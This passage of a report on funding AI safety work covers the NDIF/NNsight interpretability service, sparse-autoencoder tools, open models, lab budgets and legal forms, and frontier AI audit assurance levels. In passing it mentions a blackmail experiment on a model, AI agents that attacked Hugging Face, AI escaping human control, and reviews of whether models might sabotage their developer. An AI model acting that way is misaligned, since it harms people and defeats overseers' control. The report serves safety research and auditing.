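Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free programming library. It extends PyTorch, the software in which many of them already write experiments on neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example in which a model completes two sentences, one about which city the Colosseum is in and one about the Louvre. The experiment copies an activation from the first sentence into the second. Adapted to run remotely, its core is three lines:

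```python
with model.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    layer.output[0][1, 6] = layer.output[0][0, 5]
    result = model.output.save()
```

The first line sends the experiment to NDIF. The second replaces the activation for "Louvre" at one layer with the activation for "Colosseum", and the third saves the model's final output. The model then outputs Rome instead of Paris as the Louvre's location, which suggests that the copied activation carries information about which landmark the sentence describes.

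In the version that the paper describes, the experiment then goes through these steps:

1. The researcher's computer loads an outline of the model, with the sizes of its parts but no weights.
2. NNsight records the operations in the block without carrying them out. The record is an "intervention graph", a diagram of values and operations joined by arrows. Arrows called getters take values out of the model, and arrows called setters put values back in.
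3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which puts it in a queue for the chosen model.
4. The server has already loaded that model, across several GPUs if necessary. It runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the points the arrows mark.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher chose to save.

If V and A are the model's values and operations, and V′ and A′ are the experiment's, then getters are pairs in V × A′ and setters are pairs in V′ × A. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 during the same run.

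Returning only the saved values keeps downloads small. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or word fragment). At two bytes per number, saving all these numbers for a 1,000-token text would require downloading about 1.3 gigabytes.

The graph also lets many people share one copy of a model, because no user can change its weights for the others. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, let researchers run any code, so each researcher needed a separate copy.

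In June 2025, two months after presenting the paper at a conference, the NNsight team released a trial version that accepts any code inside the block (NDIF, 2025). NNsight now runs the researcher's code in a separate thread, which waits for the model to compute each value it needs. This is easier to use and debug, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had called sharing a model unsafe when users can run arbitrary code, so the server now needs another way to protect users from one another. NNsight had reached version 0.8.4 by 23 November 2026. A funder who had paid only for the software in the paper would have bought a design that the team replaced within months.

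### What the paper measured

The main benefit is that researchers don't have to load the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a server of their own with four advanced GPUs. These are the times in seconds, with each experiment covering 32 examples:

| Model | Own server: loading | Own server: experiment | NDIF: setting up | NDIF: experiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
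| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Each experiment takes longer on NDIF because data has to travel over the network. A researcher who already has such a server and keeps the model loaded would therefore finish sooner on their own server if they ran more than about 28 experiments with OPT-66B, or about 114 with Llama. This comparison matters less to the many researchers who don't have such a server.

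The team also simulated up to 100 people using a small model at once. The typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users because the server handled requests one at a time. The simulated prompts were at most 24 tokens (word fragments) long, so real experiments would probably produce longer queues.

The paper's survey of 184 interpretability papers also supports the case for funding such a service, because it found that researchers mostly study small, weak models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In 2019–2020 the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Cost is probably one reason, but small models are also easier to understand, so cheaper access alone may not close the gap.

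### What NDIF offers now, and a European copy

In June 2026 NDIF was using one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four older A40 GPUs each. These servers are a small part of an NCSA cluster that has eight H200 servers and 100 A40 servers, according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were ready to use. NDIF marked two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, as "warm", which probably means it loads them on request. In autumn 2025 NDIF had recruited testers for a system that does this.

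The largest models can't all stay loaded at once because the H200 server has only about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 would take up another 671 even at one byte.

Anyone can download NNsight, but only researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly funded servers, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany therefore built a European copy on a server with eight GPUs. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week test with 16 researchers chosen from 29 applicants. Requests rose during the test, passing 700 on one day near the end, and users rated the European copy 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use.

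The pilot also showed how much work remains after the software is written. Models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2, which needs less than one gigabyte, occupied a 48-gigabyte card. That model and two larger ones filled all eight cards. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, and users waited a long time to download activations. When the team tried another university's computing cluster, security rules blocked the standard installation, so the team had to rebuild much of the setup. Heithoff and colleagues did this work within a master's programme, which was enough for a six-week pilot, but a permanent service needs staff who stay after the students graduate.

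### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Donors supported two other widely used tools through a series of small grants. SAELens is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can look up the features that autoencoders find, see which texts activate them and test them on a model. Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia as a site where volunteers explained individual neurons, and later refocused it on autoencoders with Joseph Bloom, who maintained SAELens. Both tools became projects of a nonprofit, Decode Research.

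In its closing note on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Neuronpedia thanks the Manifund team for "being our first donors". This supports Manifund's claim to have funded it first, though the note doesn't mention the $2,500. Manifund is also right that leading companies use the tools. Google DeepMind put the public demonstration of its Gemma Scope autoencoders on Neuronpedia in 2024, and in 2025 the site began hosting diagrams made with Anthropic's open-source tools for tracing a model's computations. But $2,500 pays an engineer for only a few days, so the regrant's main effect was probably to help the project survive until larger donors noticed it.

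The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for a year of work, with Lin as the full-time engineer. Neel Nanda donated through Manifund to SAELens and Decode's other projects. Decode asked separately on Manifund for money for the computing to generate Neuronpedia's pages of features, explaining that none of its other funding was for this task. It had already produced about 20% of the pages.

Trained autoencoders can be as hard to fund as the website that displays them. Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher who was paying for his own work, used Manifund to ask for computing to train autoencoders that anyone could use. He planned to start with the small model GPT-2 and work up to models with about 8 billion parameters. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes the autoencoders that he and colleagues at the company Goodfire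 released in January 2025 for models much larger than GPT-2. Companies can fill some gaps, but they choose which models to cover and may stop when their business changes.

Lin released Neuronpedia's code and 4 terabytes of its data in March 2025 (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). If Decode runs out of money, another group can copy both and continue, but it would still need funding for servers and for analysing new models. In mid-2026, Neuronpedia and Decode had recent updates, including autoencoders for Qwen 3.5, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

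### EleutherAI and OLMo

Interpretability researchers also need models whose training they can examine. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open alternative to OpenAI's language models, and it became a nonprofit in 2023. One of its early models, GPT-J, was still on NDIF's list in April 2026. Its Pythia series, which has 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, is more useful for studying training because EleutherAI saved 154 versions of each model during training. Researchers can use these versions to find out when an ability appeared, which they couldn't do with only the finished model.

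EleutherAI's early backers included Hugging Face, Stability AI and the design company Canva. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI about $2.6 million for interpretability research in 2023. This funding is three years old, so it is a poor guide to EleutherAI's current budget.

The OLMo models, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), have much larger and more recent funding. Ai2 publishes their weights, training data, code and intermediate versions. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years ($75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia) to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. Much of Nvidia's share is hardware and software, so its stated value needs the same caution as that of other donated computing.

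The commitment is about 17 times NDIF's grant, mainly because training a model costs far more than hosting one. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest Llama model on NDIF. It is better suited to tracing a behaviour back to the training data than to studying abilities that appear only in larger models.

### A five-year budget

The budget below is for the hypothetical service with 100 user groups. It assumes two engineers at $180,000 each, including benefits, and one server with eight GPUs. Figures are in thousands of dollars and exclude university overhead.

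| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Building: engineers | 324 | 216 | 144 | 90 | 90 | 864 |
| Building: GPU server | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Upkeep: engineers | 36 | 144 | 216 | 270 | 270 | 936 |
| Upkeep: power, hosting, repairs | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Upkeep: storage, tutorials, workshops | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
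| **Total** | **760** | **460** | **460** | **460** | **460** | **2,600** |

Upkeep accounts for 18% of spending in the first year and 80% in the fourth. The engineers cost the same throughout, but as more people depend on the service, the engineers spend less time adding features and more time fixing faults, answering questions and adapting the code to new models.

If a funder gives $1.68 million for the first three years and then stops, the engineers will probably start looking for other jobs about six months before the money runs out, while the service is at its busiest. In year four nobody pays for electricity or repairs, so the server goes offline. People can still download the code, but it gradually stops working with new models and versions of PyTorch. Researchers who want to check old results have to set up the models themselves. If the 100 groups go back to renting, they spend $1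 million a year to replace a service that cost $460,000.

A second funder could keep the service going, without adding features, for $370,000 a year, which pays for one and a half engineers and the running costs. With only one engineer the cost falls to $280,000, but users would wait longer for repairs and the service would stop whenever that engineer was ill or left. If the second funder's money comes a year late, two new engineers might need six months, or $180,000 in salary, to learn the code and get it working again.

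For about the same amount, the first funder could have added 11% to the original grant as a reserve of $185,000, enough for six months of upkeep. The funder should also decide by month 30 whether to renew the grant, based on how many people use the service, how often it fails and how quickly staff fix it. If the funder asked for new publications instead, the engineers would have a reason to neglect repairs.

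NDIF faces a similar deadline in April 2028. It runs on a cluster that NSF already funds, so it may not need to replace hardware, but it will need money for its engineers.

### Reaching the most capable models

None of these tools can show the activations of a closed model such as Claude, because its developer keeps the weights private. Bau (2024) argued in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that this severely limits scientific progress because independent researchers can't examine such models. For example, no outside group could have run the blackmail experiment described earlier without Anthropic's help.

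Studying larger open-weight models is the quickest remedy, because the tools already work on them. Nanda's replication of Anthropic's Jacobian lens on Qwen suggests that some findings about one developer's models also hold for another's. But the newest of the four models on NDIF's home page in June 2026, DeepSeek R1, was 17 months old. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what NDIF's H200 server has. Even with enough hardware, researchers would have to wait for somebody to release an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones.

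Companies could instead host the experiments themselves. Researchers would send code as they do with NDIF, and the company would return the saved activations without releasing the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this technically feasible and urge companies to offer it. The difficulties are mostly commercial. Enough activations could help a competitor imitate a model, so a company would probably limit what users can save, which would rule out some experiments. The company would also decide who gets access and could withdraw it after an embarrassing result. A funder can't force a company to take part, but it can pay for the engineering and for an outside panel to choose the researchers.

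Publicly funded models give researchers the most complete access, including to the training data, which hosted access and most open-weight releases don't provide. They also cost the most. Even $152 million over five years is small compared with what frontier developers spend, so these models will probably stay well behind the best closed ones.

A philanthropist with $1 million would probably do best to spend it on engineers and memory for a service that already hosts open-weight models. The money would cover little of the cost of training a model, but it could maintain a service like the one budgeted above for more than two years. Company-hosted access deserves priority when the research question concerns something only the most capable models do, such as recognising subtle tests, and a developer has agreed in writing to provide access.

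## Setting up an independent research organisation

Engineers who maintain shared tools need an employer, as do safety researchers who work outside companies and governments. Founders have to choose a legal form early because it determines who can overrule the researchers, how much they earn and who owns their work.

### Five forms

These are the usual arrangements, though contracts can change most of them:

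| Form | Who governs it | Pay | Computing | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | A director who answers to the university | University scales | Campus and national clusters | Usually the university, except for papers |
| Stand-alone nonprofit | Its own board | Salaries the board can justify, but no shares | Rents or runs its own | The nonprofit |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor's board | Within the sponsor's pay rules | Rents it through the sponsor | The sponsor, unless they agree otherwise |
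| Public benefit corporation | Directors whom shareholders elect | Salaries and shares | Buys it with investment or revenue | The company |
| Shared workspace | The host's board runs the building, and each group governs itself | Each group decides | Each group usually arranges its own | Each group |

A university centre suits founders who already have academic posts. For example, NSF awarded the funding for NDIF to Northeastern University, so the university is responsible for how it is spent. Universities also provide students and access to clusters, but they take overhead from grants and tend to hire slowly.

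American nonprofit laboratories usually register under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charities. Donors can deduct their gifts, and nobody can own shares or take profits. FAR.AI, a laboratory of this kind in Berkeley, advertises $150,000 to $250,000 a year for a *Senior Research Engineer*. In its advert for a *Research Lead*, it warns that the job won't suit people who need equity or the largest computing clusters. Trade associations use a different section, 501(c)(6). Some of them sell voting board seats, which can give control to a few rich companies. That risk is a reason for a safety laboratory to avoid this form, and it was part of the reason RESF, the foundation behind the free operating system Rocky Linux, rejected it.

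A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives a project's money and takes on its legal duties. The project can start quickly because the sponsor already has a payroll, insurance and a bank account. The sponsor usually charges a fee. At 7%, for example, it would keep $140,000 of a $2 million grant. Its board can also refuse work that the project's leaders want to do. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave their host's limits as one reason for closing the fund. Before signing, founders should agree with the sponsor on how the project can leave and whether it can take its money and code.

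The directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but generally only shareholders can sue them for neglecting that purpose. Giving a charity control of the company can strengthen the purpose. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's company, but Bret Taylor chairs both boards, according to the OpenAI Foundation. A charity is less likely to overrule a company if the same people run both.

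### How existing organisations work

FAR.AI has combined several activities in one nonprofit since July 2022. Its researchers explore a range of safety problems, and it develops the most promising ideas through its own research, events and grants to outsiders. It then builds prototypes to show AI companies and governments that the ideas work. It also runs FAR.Labs, a workspace for about 40 people from other groups. *Programs*, a page on FAR.AI's website, says visitors can stay free for up to four weeks and longer memberships are priced to cover costs. In late 2023 the workspace was breaking even or losing a little money, according to FAR Labs.

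The same page describes a $12 million grant from Coefficient that FAR.AI passes on to academics and independent researchers. Recipients include researchers at Berkeley and ETH Zurich, so an academic can do this kind of work without leaving a university. But FAR.AI has too few people to evaluate open applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts.

Redwood Research is a nonprofit with a narrower purpose. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists three kinds of work: methods for controlling AI systems that may be working against their users, experiments on deception, and advice to governments and to companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*, by July 2022 Redwood had received over $9.4 million from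 Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its new grant provides more than three times that total each year.

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on AI models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It is now a nonprofit that publishes most of its data for free and sells research and advice. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

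Paid work can raise questions about ownership. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath and was the only AI company with access to it, which led to a dispute over disclosure. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future tests and offer AI companies equal access. He also said that employees who want to make money from work they did at Epoch may have to negotiate a price with the organisation.

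Coefficient's latest large grants show how much these three laboratories differ in size. The figure for FAR.AI comes from Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the funder's description of a September 2025 grant.

| Organisation | Grant | Length | Average per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Redwood Research | More than $70M | 2 years | More than $35M |
| Epoch AI | $68M | 3 years | $22.7M |
| FAR.AI | $28.7M | 3 years | $9.6M |

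Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of $68 million, so it is probably the first year's money.

### Workspaces and training programmes

A shared workspace lets small groups work near one another without merging. Constellation's research centre in Berkeley receives more than 300 visitors a week, and its incubator gives new organisations offices and operational support. Constellation describes the centre as a project of the Constellation Institute, a 501(c)(3) nonprofit. The institute lists 33 staff on its website, including people who handle finance, human resources and computer support, and a laboratory of five could not justify hiring for all of these roles.

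The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) does similar work on a smaller scale. It opened in September 2023 and registered as a charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. When LISA announced its opening, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was a tenant, and Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was on LISA's advisory board. Tenants know what a workspace needs, but they shouldn't decide alone who gets desks or how much to charge.

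LISA's funding also grew in stages. Open Philanthropy first gave $237,000 in general support, then £563,600. It made a third grant of £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) in March 2025, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy could see how the workspace had used each grant before making the next.

Training programmes often depend on workspaces. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has run an extension programme at LISA's offices for participants continuing their research. According to LISA, their work helped to develop sparse autoencoders for interpretability. MATS can therefore train people in London without running a laboratory there, but it still needs mentors, most of whom have research jobs elsewhere.

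Constellation's Astra Fellowship pays fellows $8,400 a month for five months and gives those doing technical experiments about $15,000 a month for computing. The total is about $117,000 per technical fellow, before the cost of mentors, staff and space. Over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. The programme chose strong applicants, so some would probably have found such jobs anyway.

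### Resolution's conditional grant

A conditional grant releases some of the money only if an agreed event happens. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution can therefore count on 67.5% of the total. The announcement doesn't give the exact conditions or the number of years the grant covers, so the grant can't be converted into a yearly figure like those above.

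Resolution was about a month old when it announced the grant in July 2026. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years, but they can't know in advance whether they will find that many good researchers. Suppose Resolution needs the full $160 million to support 80 people but only $108 million to support 40. If it received everything at once and found only 40 suitable people, it would have $52 million left over and a strong temptation to lower its standards. The condition lets Coefficient spend that money elsewhere.

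But a hiring condition can encourage weak hires. If the extra $52 million depended on reaching 60 staff, a laboratory with 55 would have a reason to accept five people it would otherwise reject. Splitting the sum into four payments of $13 million, each tied to a different staff number, would reduce the amount that depends on any one target. The funder could also ask outside scientists to review senior appointments. It could ask how much computing the laboratory has used so far and which experiments are waiting for more.

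Both of Resolution's conditions concern its growth, not whether its research works. This makes sense in the first two years, since developing useful theory may take longer than hiring. A funder would still need to agree a separate date for judging the research.

The base also includes a small budget for regranting, which Resolution plans to spend on other groups' alignment research and on shared infrastructure it depends on. This is a sensible way to fund shared tools, because a large user knows which ones it most needs.

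### The order of work

Founders should settle the legal home first because contracts and bank accounts depend on it. A laboratory can work under a fiscal sponsor while it applies for charitable status. Founders should also check that nobody else is using their chosen name. Resolution launched as Sequent, then found a start-up with the same name and changed its own two weeks after the launch, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

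The next step is to appoint a board. Most members should neither work for the laboratory nor represent its main funder, because the board may have to dismiss the director or turn down a grant. At least one member should understand accounts, since researchers often don't.

One of the first few hires should run operations, or the founders will spend their time on payroll and visas. FAR.AI's hiring process for senior engineers consists of a 72-minute programming test, a short call, two one-hour interviews and a paid trial of one to two weeks. A trial shows more about a candidate than an interview does, but someone has to supervise it. For staff abroad, FAR.AI uses an employer of record, a company that employs them locally on its behalf.

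A laboratory should sign a large computing contract only once it knows what its first researchers will run. FAR.AI manages its own cluster on rented machines, according to *Infrastructure Engineer*, so it needs specialist staff as well as chips. At the illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, Astra's computing allowance would pay for about eight advanced chips running all month. Many new laboratories could begin with short rentals on that scale and sign longer, cheaper contracts later. Resolution expects to spend heavily on AI models to do research and on its own experiments, but plans no large training runs.

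Security has to be in place before any confidential model or data arrives. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold their most capable models from groups with weak security, and says a large organisation can spread the cost over more research. If good security cost $1.2 million a year, it would come to $20,000 per person in a laboratory of 60 and $120,000 per person in a laboratory of ten. Small groups may therefore do better to share a secure facility.

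The laboratory should write its publication policy before it has a controversial result. By default, Resolution publishes openly and quickly after checking whether a result could help someone cause harm. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists "publishing useful results" among LISA's charitable purposes. A charity with that purpose would need a good reason to keep a paying client's results secret.

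Founders should look for a second funder well before the first grant ends. Coefficient is currently Resolution's only funder, and Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown some success. Raising money may be easier with results than with only a plan, but until then the laboratory depends on one donor. If even 10% of its early funding came from someone else, a second funder would already know its work.

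The last step is to build a reserve. A laboratory with ten people paid $200,000 each would spend about $2.5 million a year on staff, including taxes and benefits. Computing and an office would add $1 million, bringing the total to $3.5 million, so a six-month reserve would be $1.75 million. Hiring takes time, so the laboratory might spend only $2 million in its first year. If the grant allows it to keep unspent money, the remaining $1.5 million would cover most of the reserve.

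Some funders discourage reserves by giving only to organisations in urgent need. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that this punishes groups that protect their core work and rewards those that put it at risk. Funders should ask what a reserve is for and subtract from a grant only the part of the reserve above an agreed limit.

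### Signs of trouble

An organisation has grown too fast for its management when decisions wait for one founder or new staff have nobody to guide them. When FAR.AI had 12 staff, it interviewed only exceptional candidates and postponed faster growth until it had more managers, according to its advert *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*. *Research Engineer* reports that it had more than 50 staff by mid-2026. A funder considering a larger grant should ask how many people each manager supervises and which management posts are empty.

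Dependence on one funder is easier to measure. A reasonable warning level is half of income, but most of these organisations would exceed it:

- Coefficient has given about 96% of the donations to Epoch that have published amounts. This leaves out donations below $70,000 and income from clients.
- In January 2026 FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). Open Philanthropy's $28.7 million grant could be up to 96% of that total.
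- Resolution has no other funder yet.

Donors should ask how many months a laboratory could continue without its largest funder, and whether it has ever published something that funder disliked. Refusing to support any laboratory that gets more than 50% of its funding from one source would make it more dependent on that source.

American tax law is another reason to find more donors. A charity funded by gifts normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public or the government, and each private donor's gifts count only up to 2% of the total. If a laboratory received $50 million from one private foundation and nothing else, only $1 million would count as public support. It could then lose its status as a public charity and face the stricter rules for private foundations.

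Departures are harder to interpret. AI companies can offer shares, which nonprofits can't match, and LISA reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired its residents. A training programme may count such hires as a success, but a laboratory that loses its only expert on a subject may have to end a project. Some former staff continue to work on safety elsewhere, as Hobbhahn did when he left Epoch, which he co-founded, to start Apollo. Others move on to different things, such as Tamay Besiroglu, another Epoch co-founder, who left with three employees to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work. A funder should therefore ask where people went and why, as well as how many left.

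A laboratory may also drift towards whatever is easiest to fund. Mowshowitz compares constantly having to justify one's work to funders with the pressures he thinks have damaged academic science. One way to check for this drift is to ask the director which projects they would drop if next year's money were unrestricted. Epoch seems fairly safe from it, as only about a tenth of its listed donations in 2026 were for a named research project, a $2.74 million tracker of data centres. Client work could still influence its priorities, though Epoch requires control over what it publishes.

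### One large laboratory or many small groups

Resolution's $160 million grant is about two and a half times the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. At that round's average of $549,000 per grant, the same money would have paid for about 290 grants.

Resolution's founders think a large organisation will work faster because researchers in different areas can fill gaps in each other's work. For example, debate between AI systems might in theory reward honest answers, but training experts would still have to check whether real systems learn to behave that way. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, they do so six times in three years, whereas people in the same building can talk every day. Resolution also wants to automate much of its research, which needs more engineers and computing than small groups can usually afford.

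One organisation can lose the variety that separate groups provide. To reduce this risk, Resolution plans to give each research director substantial freedom over hiring and research direction. But all the directors report to Irving, so a mistake in his judgement could affect every team. Resolution also admits that it may take experienced people whom new groups need as founders. Hiring them could also leave fewer good mentors for researchers who still need close mentoring, whom Resolution doesn't plan to hire.

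Coefficient Giving also argues that large early grants give organisations time to hire and plan. It expects much more philanthropic money to go to AI safety, and thinks a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years. For example, a laboratory of ten people that can safely double each year would have 40 after two years if it were funded now, but would only start growing from ten if the money came then.

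Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and growth on that scale could lower quality. The time needed to help new staff seems manageable. If a laboratory tripled its staff within a year and each newcomer needed 100 hours of an experienced colleague's time, each existing employee would lose 200 hours, or about 11% of a working year. The greater danger is that the laboratory accepts weaker candidates to meet its plan, or starts more projects than its leaders understand.

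There is little direct evidence on how growth affects the quality of safety research. Coefficient itself says not every organisation should grow. Its argument is strongest for a laboratory that already has good managers and more strong candidates than it can afford to hire. A laboratory that has trouble filling its current posts should fix that before accepting a larger budget.

A shared workspace can provide some of the benefits of a large organisation at much lower cost. LISA's 2025 grant was about 1% of the size of Resolution's, and it helped researchers from many groups work in one building. It wouldn't pay for their salaries, large experiments or the security needed for confidential models, so Resolution has a better case for funding when research needs those things.

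Now that Coefficient has funded Resolution, most other donors would probably do more good by supporting small groups and the workspaces they use. With $5 million, a donor could give eight new groups $500,000 each and spend $1 million on offices and shared administration. If two groups produced promising work, the donor could help them grow and let the others finish their projects.

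## Organising independent audits of AI companies

Research groups such as Redwood and Apollo also examine AI companies' models and safety claims. Donors who want to fund this work need to know how much each kind of check can reveal, because the cheapest checks rely on what a company chooses to publish.

### Scorecards, model tests and audits

Scorecards compare companies mainly by what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, gives a company one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, experts grade companies' safety practices using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition.

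Nobody needs a company's permission to publish a scorecard, so even uncooperative companies get a score. But a company that frankly described its poor security could do well on transparency, and graders can't mark a company down for a failure that nobody has disclosed.

Testing a single model produces new evidence, but the results are hard to generalise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that evaluators give a model questions or tasks and study its responses, and that a company may then add safeguards or postpone a release. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test conditions. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more as testers move from a model alone to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together.

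A frontier AI audit covers a company's practices as well as its models, and uses information that isn't public. Suppose a company offers a chatbot with strong filters, while 300 of its engineers use a more capable version without them. A scorecard would record any policy the company had published on internal use, and a model test would probably examine the chatbot. An auditor would ask for a list of every model in use, then check who can access the unfiltered one and what happens when it misbehaves.

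### Auditing the company as a whole

The most detailed plan for such audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI. The plan covers four categories of risk:

- people deliberately misusing AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- AI systems behaving in ways that nobody intended, from deleting files to escaping human control
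- thieves or saboteurs getting at model weights, research or customers' data
- harm that arises from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Every incident that fell outside the categories either involved no frontier AI or did little harm. The plan leaves out slow changes to society as a whole, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since an auditor can't easily trace these to one company's decisions.

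The plan calls for auditing whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. An auditor may approve the flagship product without examining a riskier internal model. A company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation gains control of other software. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without any of the service's safeguards.

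Auditors should therefore examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Hardware records can reveal work that a company hasn't mentioned. Suppose a company has 100,000 advanced chips, and its records account for the use of 92,000 of them over 90 days. The other 8,000 could have done 17.3 million chip-hours of work, enough for a substantial training run and worth about $43 million at the price of $2.50 an hour used earlier. The gap may only be due to bad record-keeping, but the auditor should find out whether it is.

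### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Auditors can still conclude that a company's safety is poor in an audit at a high AAL.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor sends requests to several versions of one system, reads the model's written reasoning and can switch off its safety filters. The company also supplies some internal documents and interviews about that system. The auditor has to take almost everything else on trust, including whether the documents match what staff do. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The testing could still miss a weakness that takes more skill to bring out.

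At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor spends several months examining some of the models' internals, samples of training data and logs, and records of who approved each release. The auditor also reads the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, which can reveal whether it reported only the favourable ones, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor still has to trust that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The auditor would typically conclude that the company followed its own rules for a particular release.

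At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, auditors work with the company for years. They have full access to all its models, can question anyone relevant and watch major decisions as staff make them. Automated monitoring and a full account of computing use would expose most attempts at concealment. Auditors have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could conclude that the company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size.

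At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that the company may use great resources to cheat. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering and use logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They still have to trust that nobody has secretly invented a way to evade the checks or broken well-tested encryption. Their conclusions could support an agreement between rival countries, such as the United States and China.

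The costs below are the framework's own rough estimates, and the last column gives its forecast from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---:|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Several months | About $1M or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 at best |
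| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 at best |

### How far practice has moved

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. As an example, they cited a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic supplied unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

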